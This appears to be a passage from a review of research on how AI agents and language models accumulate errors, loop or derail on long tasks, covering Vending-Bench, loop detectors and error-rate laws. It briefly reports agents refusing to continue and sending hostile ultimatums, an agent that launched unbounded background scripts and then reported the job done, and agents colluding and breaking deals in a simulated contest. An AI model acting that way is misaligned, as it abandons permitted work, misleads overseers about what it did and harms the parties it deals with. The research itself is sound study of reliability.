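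Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, tested the formula on six models with 124 to 410 million parameters, tiny by current standards. They asked each model whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. The formula correctly predicted whether tipping was immediate or delayed in 16 of 18 cases. Always predicting immediate tipping would have been right in 13 cases. Their significance test compares the formula with a coin flip, but a guesser with that baseline's 72% accuracy would get at least 16 right about 9% of the time. Only five cases were not immediate, so there is very little evidence for the formula's more interesting use, predicting how long good output will last.

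In *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026), Johnson and Huo added a model with 12 billion parameters and got 19 of 21 cases right, again compared with a coin flip. They also simulated one full transformer layer with 50 sets of random weights. Every run reached a tipping point, at step 5.1 on average, compared with step 4 for the simplified head.

For larger systems, they rely on data that others collected, including 207,443 chatbot messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. A larger share of undesirable content earlier in a conversation raised the odds of more in the next message (odds ratio 4.7), but the length of the conversation made no clear difference. Undesirable messages also clustered more than they did when the researchers shuffled the order of messages within each conversation. This rules out a simple mixture of good and bad conversations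 as the explanation, but a rate that rises gradually during a conversation would also produce clusters.

Johnson and Huo acknowledge that this analysis uses labels on the messages and does not test the vectors directly. It also does not distinguish their mechanism from a smooth accumulation of evidence. If a model's earlier answers act as examples in its prompt, smooth accumulation would also make past bad content matter more than length.

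Johnson and Huo ran all of these tests themselves, even where the data came from elsewhere. A stronger test would use prompts that a model answers well at first, calculate n* before the model responds, and repeat each prompt many times at an ordinary temperature. If the formula holds, the tipping points should cluster around n*. If the model has a constant 10% chance of tipping at each statement, the tipping points should scatter widely, with about a third of runs tipping within the first four statements and another third lasting beyond ten.

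## Agents that fall into loops or break down

An agent is a language model that a program calls repeatedly. At each step the program sends the model the task, a list of tools and the history so far, and the model responds with a tool call, such as reading a file or sending an email. The program runs the call, adds it and its result to the history, and sends the model the longer text at the next step. As in a conversation between two models, each output feeds the next input, but here the results come from a file system, a website or a simulated shop.

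Errors can outlast the step that produced them. If a model wrongly writes that a supplier cheated it, the sentence stays in the history, where nothing distinguishes it from a fact. The agent may also have changed something outside the text, such as by deleting a file, and that change remains even if the history is cleared. When the program drops or summarises older history, it can remove an early mistake, but also the record that would have prevented a new one.

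### One business, five runs

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests agents on a simple job over a very long run. The agent runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It finds wholesalers by web search, orders stock by email, and directs a second agent to do physical work such as filling the machine and setting prices. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies. Each tool call advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, typically about 25 million tokens, and ends early if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which is its cash plus the wholesale value of unsold stock.

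Every model played five times from the same start. One person, new to the task, played once for comparison.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Runs that made a profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 3 of 5 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 4 of 5 |
| Human | $844 | $844 | 1 of 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $420 | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 1 of 5 |

Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged $572 over five runs, but no run ended near that figure. Four failed within a few days without a sale, so they ended at $500 or less, and the fifth must have ended between $859 and $955. Every run had the same task, so the spread comes from chance in the model's sampling and in the simulated suppliers and customers, not from differences in task difficulty. Five runs are too few to measure how often a model derails, but a gradual decline in quality would not produce this kind of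 split.

Most derailments began with the same misreading. A supplier's email gives an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent orders a restock, although the goods may arrive later in the day. The restock fails. Trying again a few hours later would solve the problem, but in the derailed runs the agent built on the false premise that something had gone badly wrong:

- In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that the business had closed, then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. By message 391 it was refusing to go on, and the run ended at message 1,076 with an empty reply.
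- In its worst run, o3-mini began to describe tool calls in ordinary sentences instead of making them, and went on doing so for about 1,300 messages, until the simulation stopped.
- Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of not delivering and emailed it every day, with ultimatums that shrank from 30 days to one second.
- Gemini 2.0 Flash declared at message 245 that the business had failed. Around message 1,081 it connected the date of a delivery email with its failed restock, and it then made some sales.

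The last case is a recovery, which Backlund and Petersson call rare. The o3-mini run allows a rough estimate of how rare. About half of its 1,300 messages were automatic reminders to use the tools, which leaves some 650 replies from the model. If each reply had even a 1% chance of returning to the right format, only about one episode in 700 would last that long. The chance probably fell during the run, though, because each reply added another example of an agent describing a call without making it, and examples in the context make similar replies more likely.

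### Breakdown and the full context window

Backlund and Petersson conclude that a growing input cannot be the whole explanation for why agents break down in Vending-Bench. The agents saw only a window of the last 30,000 tokens of their history, plus any notes they chose to look up. Across nine models, the average day on which the window filled had a correlation of only 0.167 with the average day on which sales stopped. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its window filled, and Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before.

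That correlation depends on a single model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 although its window didn't fill until day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. A high correlation wouldn't confirm the suspicion either, because any agent that does little per day fills its window late. Three of the nine models stopped selling within about a week after their windows filled, so a full window may matter for some of them. Comparing dates within single runs would be more informative than comparing averages across models.

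Changing the window size gives better evidence. GPT-4o mini did worse with a window of 60,000 tokens than with a smaller one, but its sales still stalled with only 10,000. So a large amount of old text can hurt performance, but an agent can also break down without it.

These models date from early 2025. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a successor benchmark that runs for a full simulated year, adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands, and scores only the final cash balance, averaged over five runs. Its maker, Andon Labs, estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000. *AutoVend* (2026) notes a further version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents compete, each running one machine. In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had the best average balance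 in such a contest, at $11,182. These remain among the longest tests available. A slide from a conference talk published by AI Engineer (2026) lists 2,000 turns for both, against 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks on it. An average balance doesn't show how many runs derailed, so the newer scores give little evidence on whether breakdowns have become rarer or merely lose less money.

### A meltdown detector that misses loops

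Reading traces by hand is impractical for thousands of runs, so Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tried to count breakdowns automatically in *Beyond pass@1*. They ran ten open models on 396 tasks, divided evenly among three domains and four lengths, from under five minutes to over two hours of human work. Each model attempted each task three times with a plain program and three times with one that added a notepad, which produced 23,392 completed episodes.

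With the plain program, the average success rate fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest. Khanal and colleagues also gave partial credit by splitting each task into three to six weighted subtasks. Partial-credit scores fell from 0.90 to 0.44 for software tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length. If an agent risks breaking down at each step, the number of steps matters more than how long the task takes a person.

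By "meltdown" they mean a change from coherent work, even if mistaken, to incoherent behaviour such as looping, contradicting earlier observations or inventing tool results. Their detector looks at the last five tool calls and calculates the entropy

H = −Σ p_i · log₂ p_i,

where p_i is the share of those calls that went to tool i. Entropy is 0 when all five calls use one tool and rises as the calls spread over more tools. The detector flags a meltdown at the first step where H is above 1.711 bits and also higher than it was five steps before. On the longest tasks it flagged 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, but no more than 4% for any other model.

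The table applies the threshold to every possible pattern of five calls, leaving aside the order of the calls.

| How five calls divide among tools | Entropy in bits | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All to one tool | 0 | No |
| 4 and 1 | 0.72 | No |
| 3 and 2 | 0.97 | No |
| 3, 1 and 1 | 1.37 | No |
| 2, 2 and 1 | 1.52 | No |
| 2, 1, 1 and 1 | 1.92 | Yes |
| Five different tools | 2.32 | Yes |

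The detector therefore fires only when an agent uses at least four different tools in five calls. An agent that repeats one search forever scores 0, and one that alternates between reading a file and running the same failing test scores 0.97, so neither can trigger it. An agent that lists a directory, reads a file, searches the web, writes a fix and runs the tests is working sensibly but scores the maximum. The second condition is meant to avoid flagging agents that explore with many tools throughout, but Khanal and colleagues' calibration set the required rise to zero, so any increase is enough.

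Pure loops also had little chance to appear in the data because, to save money, the program aborted any run that repeated an identical call three times within six steps. Khanal and colleagues have not yet done their planned check of the detector against hand-labelled meltdowns. They leave the labelling to future work, and the table for the detector's precision and recall is blank.

The paper calls it a paradox that the models with the most meltdowns are also among the best, and suggests that stronger models attempt more ambitious strategies, which sometimes spiral out of control. Given the formula, a simpler explanation is that the detector is picking up the variety of tools capable agents use on long tasks. DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 have partial-credit scores of 0.87 and 0.89 on the longest tasks. Llama 3.1 8B completes 8% of those tasks and never triggers the detector on them. A detector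 that finds no breakdowns in a model that nearly always fails is probably measuring something else, so the 19% should not be used as a meltdown rate in a risk estimate.

### Counting repeated actions

Loops are easier to define than meltdowns. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a loop whenever an agent repeats an earlier tool call with identical arguments and gets the identical result. On CodeGym, a set of tasks that agents solve through sequences of tool calls, Qwen3-8B looped at least once in 29.0% of runs when it saw its full history. When the program summarised everything beyond 4,096 tokens, the figure rose to 57.3%, and with a 2,048-token limit it rose to 64.7%. In the 4,096-token setting, looping runs contained 6.5 repeated actions on average. The published averages imply that these runs lasted about 19 steps, so roughly a third of their steps were repeats.

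*TIDE* (2026) defines a loop more narrowly. The environment must return to an earlier state, and the agent must then immediately repeat the same cycle. The loop ratio is the share of all actions spent on such repeats. *TIDE* covers 17 models in five environments, including a block-stacking puzzle (BlocksWorld), a grid with hazards (FrozenLake), simulated household chores (AlfWorld) and online shopping (WebShop).

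| Model | FrozenLake | BlocksWorld | AlfWorld | Sudoku | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 32.0% | 15.8% | 0.3% | 22.5% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 37.7% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 4.2% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.4% | 3.2% | 0.9% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 9.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.4% | 5.2% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 35.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.7% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 9.2% |
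| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The DeepSeek and Gemini models stayed at or below 1.0% in every environment. *TIDE* also reports that larger models in a family loop less. This holds for most pairs, but in FrozenLake it fails for both the Qwen3 and the Llama pairs shown here. Phi-4-reasoning hardly loops in four environments but spends over a third of its actions looping in the fifth. An analyst therefore can't assume that a model's loop rate in one environment will hold in another. The ratio also pools all runs, so 32% could mean that every run loops for about a third of its length or that about a third of the runs do nothing but loop.

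Looping is associated with failure in every study. *TIDE* finds that agents in FrozenLake progress more slowly on tasks where they loop more. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), which counts repeated sequences of three or more actions, reports a correlation of −0.69 between loops and success. Across the six Qwen and Gemini models that Chen and colleagues compared, 59.5% of runs with looping failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without it. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 48% and 12%.

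Much of this association could come from the tasks. Hard tasks take more steps, which gives an agent more chances to repeat one, and agents are more likely to fail them anyway. Chen and colleagues' training method provides a partial test. It teaches a model to prefer the action that later got it out of a loop over the repeated call. This cut the share of Qwen3-8B's runs with a loop from 57.3% to 6.1%, but success rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. For Qwen3-32B, loops fell from 38.5% to 12.9% and success rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. So loops may cause some of the larger model's failures, but the smaller one mostly loops on tasks it would have failed anyway.

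### Loops from the surrounding software

A model can repeat itself only for as long as the program allows. Most agent frameworks offer a limit on steps or turns, but developers can leave it out, disable it or attach it to the wrong part of the program. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could keep calling a model or a tool without any effective limit. The scanner reported 74 cases, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects.

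For example, the code in a project called bisheng calls the model again whenever the model's reply ends with a tool request, and it adds each web search request to the history. It doesn't count the rounds or track the time. An inner exit leaves only the part that handles tool requests, so the outer loop continues. If the model kept asking for searches, the loop would run indefinitely, with a longer and more expensive input each time.

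These 68 faults make endless loops possible, but the scan does not measure how often any of them leads to one in use. Hou and colleagues also exclude loops in which the agent merely makes no progress, since these are not visible in the code. The model's behaviour determines how often an agent gets stuck, and if the code has no limit, a stuck agent never stops.

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, provoked such cases in running systems. They told two agents on a chat server to answer each other's messages with a thought and a follow-up question, and the exchange went on for at least nine days, using only about 60,000 tokens. The agents were following instructions, so a breakdown didn't cause this loop. In another attempt, an agent asked to monitor a file started two background scripts that had no stopping condition, then reported the job done. In a third case, an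 agent mistook its own messages for those of a copy of itself and began posting its source code for comparison, but it resolved the confusion on its own after about six minutes.

### Whether a breakdown is a state

A failing state needs an entry rate, a typical duration and a chance of recovery. Suppose that an agent is either working, in which case its steps succeed, or stuck, in which case they fail. A working agent gets stuck with probability 0.5% per step, and a stuck one gets free with probability 5%. (Engineers call this a two-state Markov chain, the simplest of the chains used in reliability models.) It works for 200 steps at a time on average and is stuck for 20. In the long run it fails on

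0.005 / (0.005 + 0.05) = 9.1% of its steps.

A random stretch of 20 steps has no failed steps if the agent is working at the first step, which has probability 90.9%, and doesn't get stuck at any of the next 19, which has probability 0.995^19, also 90.9%. The probability of both is 83%. If the same 9.1% of steps failed independently, the probability of no failures would be 0.909^20, or 15%. The average number of failed steps is 1.8 either way, but stretches with at least one failure average 10.5 failed steps with the stuck state and 2.1 with independent errors.

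An agent's chance of escaping a loop or breakdown matters far more than you would expect from the average rate. The entry rate stays at 0.5% throughout the next table.

| Chance of getting free, per step | Average time stuck | Share of steps that fail | 20 steps clean | 20 steps clean, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 steps | 1.0% | 90% | 82% |
| 5% | 20 steps | 9.1% | 83% | 15% |
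| 0.5% | 200 steps | 50% | 45% | one in a million |

Averaging over many runs would hide the switch here too. The agent starts in the working state, so the chance that a given step fails rises from 0.5% at step 1 to 3.9% at step 10, 6.2% at step 20 and 8.6% at step 50, then levels off.

Khanal and colleagues argue that correlated errors make long tasks fail more often than independent errors would. In the example, clustering has the opposite effect, because it leaves more stretches without errors at the same average error rate. Their argument can still hold if an agent usually repairs a single error and fails only when errors come in a row. But their figures don't require that explanation. Khanal and colleagues predict a model's success rate on long tasks by raising its success rate on short tasks to the fourth power. They cite Qwen3 30B, which reaches 22% against a predicted 33%, but eight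 of their ten models do as well as this rule predicts or better.

An agent's chance of recovering from a loop can vary widely with the difficulty of the task. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026), models travelled from one Wikipedia page to another by choosing links, with at most 30 steps and a list of the pages already visited. Gemini 3 Pro entered a loop in 13% of the 200 easy games, where the shortest route was three or four links, and recovered in 62% of those. That leaves about ten unrecovered loops, and the model lost ten easy games. If recovery means going on to win, unrecovered loops account for practically every loss at that level. In hard games, where the shortest route was seven or eight links, recovery was close to zero. A fixed chance of recovery, whether 5% or any other figure, would misdescribe this agent, because escaping a loop depends on whether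 the model can find a better link.

Chen and colleagues came close to answering where the state resides by editing the record. They took 300 histories from summarised runs and, in one version of each, deleted the most recent completed call and its result. Qwen3-8B repeated that call in 48.8% of samples, against 3.3% when the record was intact. This kind of loop therefore doesn't require a lasting condition in the model. If the text doesn't show that a search has been made, the model often repeats it, and the loop continues if the next summary also omits it. *Probing an Embodied LLM* suggests a similar mechanism, in which moderate noise in the agent's observations may make loops rarer, perhaps because the text then changes from one round to the next.

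But missing records explain only part of the looping. In 25.2% of the summarised runs, the model repeated a call that its context still contained word for word. When a blocker refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result, Qwen3-8B still proposed a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the blocker (69.8%). Summaries that listed every past action did not help much either, since 52.0% to 62.7% of those runs still looped. In these cases the model has the right information in its context but does not use it, which looks more like a weakness present at every step than a state the model has entered.

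The long derailments in Vending-Bench are the strongest candidates for a distinct failure state. They begin at an identifiable point, last for hundreds of messages and rarely end. But nobody has rerun one from just before the false premise appeared, or deleted the premise afterwards to see whether the agent returns to its task. Researchers have studied how earlier errors affect later ones under tighter control, on tasks where they can check every step. Until someone edits a derailed run in the same way, an analyst can treat the derailment as a state when counting failures, with an entry rate per step and a duration that the program's limits may cut short.

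## Accuracy on tasks of controlled length and difficulty

Researchers study how errors depend on length with tasks such as adding up a list of numbers, where they can set the number of steps in advance and check every step with a program. They can't do this with a simulated vending business, which has no fixed number of steps and no way to mark each one right or wrong.

### What a constant error rate looks like

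If a model gets each step right with probability 99.9%, independently of the others, and one wrong step makes the task fail, its chance of success is 90% over 100 steps, 37% over 1,000 and under 1% over 5,000. The chance falls exponentially with the number of steps, with no threshold at which the model suddenly starts to fail.

A gradual decline in accuracy can still look like a sudden collapse when it is plotted against something other than the number of steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player moves one disk at a time and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving a stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the task.

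| Disks | Moves | Chance of a flawless solution at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

Plotted against disks, success stays high up to about eight and is nearly gone by twelve, although the error rate per move never changes.

Small gains in accuracy per step greatly increase the length of task a model can finish without error. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the length at which the chance of a flawless run drops to s as ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the accuracy per step. For s = 50%, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. These gains in accuracy are less than one percentage point when measured on single steps.

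The constant rate is only a baseline, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out, because an agent can repair an error and because errors can depend on one another. The general form uses the hazard λ_t, the chance that the first failure comes at step t given none before:

chance of no failure in N steps = (1 − λ_1)(1 − λ_2)…(1 − λ_N).

The probability of a flawless run is the product of the probabilities of getting each step right, given that all earlier steps were right. It therefore does not depend on what a model does after its first mistake. If flawless runs become rarer than a constant error rate per step predicts, something other than visible past errors must be raising that rate.

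### All-or-nothing scoring

Scoring can create a cliff in much the same way. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that such jumps might be a product of the scoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts their argument that exact-match scores jump with model size, while the probability that a model gives to the correct tokens changes smoothly.

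Suppose a ten-token answer counts only if every token is right. As accuracy per token rises from 70% to 80%, 90%, 95% and 99%, the score rises from 3% to 11%, 35%, 60% and 90%. Some jumps remain even with continuous scores, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate. For example, training runs that differ only in their random seed sometimes end up in two separate groups.

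That debate was about model size, but the same arithmetic applies to task length and difficulty. The sudden drop in accuracy is still real for the user, since a bank transfer with one of ten digits wrong still goes to the wrong account. A sensible procedure is to fit and extrapolate the error rate per step, then convert it into whole-task failures.

### Earlier mistakes and later ones

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the rate per step is constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigns numbers from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model had all the knowledge it needed and did not have to plan. The main test covered seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without writing out any reasoning.

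All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. A turn counted as correct if the update was right, even if the total was already wrong, so earlier errors didn't count against later turns.

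The decline could come from the growing length of the text or from the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models did worse than on the first turn, so length alone lowered their accuracy somewhat. Three far larger models (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect in that condition, but their accuracy also fell steadily as the share of planted errors rose.

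The edited-record test shows that past errors cause later ones, though nobody has run it on a derailed vending agent. The effect grows with the number of errors in the history, with no sign of a threshold. It also seems to come from the text itself, because removing the earlier turns reduced it.

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. An analyst who measured clustering with reasoning off could therefore badly overstate it for the same model with reasoning on.

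Errors also carry over in other settings. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) altered the correctness of a model's own earlier text and found that later correctness depended on it. Length had a separate negative effect, which levelled off early. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites repeated runs of tool-using agents in which, for the same model and task, a departure from the standard sequence of calls was associated with a 22.7-point higher chance of another at the next call. This association is weaker evidence than the experiment that altered earlier text.

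Reasoning also lengthens what a model can do in one go. Sinha and colleagues looked for the largest number of words whose values a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, these would correspond to one error in about 9,800 steps for GPT-5 and one in about 540 for Gemini. (A model can add numbers in any order, so the task has no long chain that it must follow.)

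### Flawless answers run out faster than a constant rate predicts

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, measured how the share of completely correct answers changes with problem length on three tasks. The model shifts each letter of a string to the next letter of a small alphabet, adds long numbers, or multiplies strings of Pauli operators, which are symbols from quantum mechanics with a short multiplication table. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without tools and usually on 100 problems per length.

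A constant error rate failed to fit all 19 combinations of model and task, by a wide margin. Accuracy stayed near 100% for longer and then fell faster. Hou and colleagues describe this with

share correct = exp(−β · N · α^(N−1)),

where β is the error rate on a one-step task and α, which ranged from 1.003 to 1.10, sets how quickly the rate grows with length. If α is 1 the rate is constant. Three other smooth curves fitted about as well. The length at which half the answers were correct hardly depended on the choice, differing by 6% in the typical case, and it ranged from 7 to 344 steps.

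Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose another smooth law. They suppose that small errors in attention accumulate with length and produce a wrong token when their sum crosses a threshold. The law's two parameters are a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which an answer can plausibly go wrong. With q = 2, the predicted accuracy at length c is 1 − exp(−1/(r·c²)). They tested the law on eight tasks, three models with reasoning and about 200,000 prompts. It mostly fitted well, but it deviated in some cases and failed completely in one.

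The table sets each law so that half the answers are correct at 100 steps.

| Steps | Constant rate | Hou and colleagues' law, α = 1.01 | Raju and Netrapalli's law, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 71% | 81% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 2% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | about 0% | 4% |

A tester with no data beyond 100 steps would have little basis for choosing between 2% and 16% at 200.

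Hou and colleagues conclude that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones. Mistakes in the hidden reasoning could cause this, but wrong steps in the answer cannot, because the score counts only flawless answers. Every step, including the first, may also get harder when the whole task is longer. A mixture of easy and hard problems cannot be the main cause, because it bends the curve the opposite way, as it did with repeated harmful requests.

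Splitting a task into pieces directly tests whether the error rate per step is constant, because if it were, splitting would not change the overall risk of error. When Hou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro multiply the Pauli strings in pieces, the length at which half the answers were correct rose from about 80 to 136 with two pieces and 155 with three. The error rate per step therefore does depend on length. The gain depends on reassembling the pieces correctly, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 18% to 24% of its otherwise correct answers when doing so.

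### A count that stays wrong

An average error rate can hide differences in how parts of a task fail. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record, the model had to add two numbers, write a running count of records, and flag any code it had seen before. The model's own answers stayed in the context. Serval scored each part separately over 20 runs.

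Errors in processing the current record stayed at roughly 0.4% per step throughout, and the count was right at all 8,000 steps. But the hazard for errors in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Extrapolating from the first 200 steps would predict that 47% of runs finish without a duplicate error, but 19 of the 20 runs made one.

Part of that rise comes from the design, because repeats of codes from 150 or 300 steps back can occur only late in a run. The model missed 20 of 80 repeats at a distance of 150. At short distances it did no worse in the second half than in the first. False alarms also rose, from 1 in 3,860 new codes to 39 in 3,740. The increase remained when Serval counted only steps with an error-free history, so it did not depend on earlier mistakes, though that count included just five errors after step 200.

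Errors in the count persisted most clearly. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before every message, the count went wrong at some point in all 20 runs. The hazard was only 0.7% per step, but 63% of all lines had a wrong count. If the model never recovered after its count went wrong, that hazard would produce wrong counts on 67% of lines.

To see what keeps the error going, he removed the irrelevant text and, at about step 100, changed one count in the model's history to 10 too high. All 20 runs carried on from the wrong value. When a short reminder of the true count preceded each later message, all 20 returned to it within two steps. So the error is carried forward in the text. A single reminder was less reliable. Of 15 runs disturbed by the irrelevant text, four recovered and stayed right, four recovered and then relapsed, and five never recovered.

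The number of errors counted here depends on the scoring rule. After the planted error, the model kept adding one correctly, so scoring each update would count one mistake, while scoring each value counts a hundred.

### The dispute over "accuracy collapse"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) reports an apparently abrupt failure. The study tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles of adjustable size, with 25 samples per size. Accuracy fell progressively as the puzzles grew, then collapsed to nearly zero beyond a size that depended on the model. In the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight disks. Giving the models the solution algorithm did not help. Past the collapse, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more.

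Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, raised two main objections. First, the models were cutting long answers short, and one had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Several models did very well when asked for a program that prints the moves for Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, though he ran too few trials for a firm figure. Second, some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross by boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is present. At most five pairs can cross in a three-person boat, but the original tests included more pairs, and all of those cases were scored as failures.

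The second objection is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues later dropped the cases with six or more pairs. They note that the models already mostly failed on the three-pair puzzle, which takes 11 crossings.

The first objection explains less. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit would allow around 12 disks, well past the number at which accuracy collapsed. With eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first illegal move typically came after about 40 to 50 moves, and a list cut short for convenience would not contain an illegal move. Writing a program is a different task, because the program's length hardly grows with the number of disks. A program shows that a model knows the method, but not how often it makes errors when carrying the method out.

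Those early mistakes are also evidence against a constant error rate. A rate of 2% per move, which puts the first mistake at move 50 on average, would spoil almost half of five-disk solutions, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. Its error rate per move must therefore be higher in the larger puzzle from early on, much as Hou and colleagues found for longer strings. The 25 samples also can't show that the collapse is complete, since no successes in 25 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 11%.

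To avoid the output limit, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. In ten trials per size, the model still began to fail Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. But it did well on solvable River Crossing puzzles with as many as 100 pairs.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a differently built system that gets past the failure at eight disks. It breaks the work into small pieces and completed more than a million steps without a mistake. To have even a 50% chance of doing that, a system must average fewer than one uncorrected error per 1.5 million steps.

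Overall, the puzzle results fit a smooth law with a rising error rate per step, and Raju and Netrapalli offer their formula as an alternative to the idea of collapse. The drop in reasoning length is the only finding that such a law does not predict. If models stop attempting a full solution once a puzzle looks too long, that change in behaviour could be abrupt. Counting the failed answers at each puzzle size that are complete lists with an illegal move, and those that the model cut short, would show how much of the collapse this change explains.

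### Difficulty apart from length

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' River Crossing results also show that length is a poor measure of difficulty. The model had little trouble with 100 pairs when the boat held four. The hardest cases had only four or five pairs but a boat for three, which leaves few sequences of crossings that work. Shojaee and colleagues found models that solved more than half of the Hanoi puzzles needing about 100 moves but consistently failed other puzzles needing about ten. A failure rate per step measured on one task is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another.

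Difficulty can also be measured by asking people to judge it. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues found that language models made more errors on questions that people rated as harder, but that no level of difficulty was low enough for the models to be trusted not to err. A failure-rate model that follows a logistic curve in difficulty would predict almost no errors on very easy questions, so it needs an extra term for errors that have little to do with difficulty.

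*Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) varies the load on a model that copies out a text while replacing certain words according to a list of rules. The length of the text, the share of words to replace and the number of rules can each be set separately. The paper reports the effect of a higher share of replacements as a factor that multiplies the odds of an error, the same scale as the multiplying methods for human operators. Load changed both the average quality and how much difficulty varied between individual requests. A curve fitted to averages would miss the change in variation, and so would miss the requests most likely to fail.

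### Where a break may remain

Counting is the best candidate for a task where accuracy truly breaks as length increases. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), a representative frontier model gave the exact count at every length up to 317, apart from a few isolated slips, then went from succeeding to failing within a narrow band of lengths. Other models did the same, at different lengths. The boundary shifts when the answer must be in another form, such as English words, and one scan can place it 20% to 30% away from where other scans do. Exact scoring also makes the boundary look sharper, because a count that is off by one scores the same as a wild guess. Testing each length inside the band many times would show whether the success rate passes through intermediate values.

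Serval's runs hint at a different kind of break, one that separates whole runs from each other. With Qwen3-32B, five of 20 runs had at least one error within the first 25 steps and six had none in 400. Only two of 20 runs with the 8B model fell into either group. If this pattern holds in larger samples, the bigger model has something closer to good and bad runs than a steady error rate, and a single hazard fitted to all its runs would describe neither kind.

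## Success against task length in METR's data

METR, a research non-profit, measures how the success of AI agents falls as tasks get longer. Its software tasks are much closer to real work than adding numbers or moving disks, but a program scores only the final result, so the scores do not show at which step a run failed. Analysts have to use success rates on tasks of different lengths to infer how the chance of failure changes during a task.

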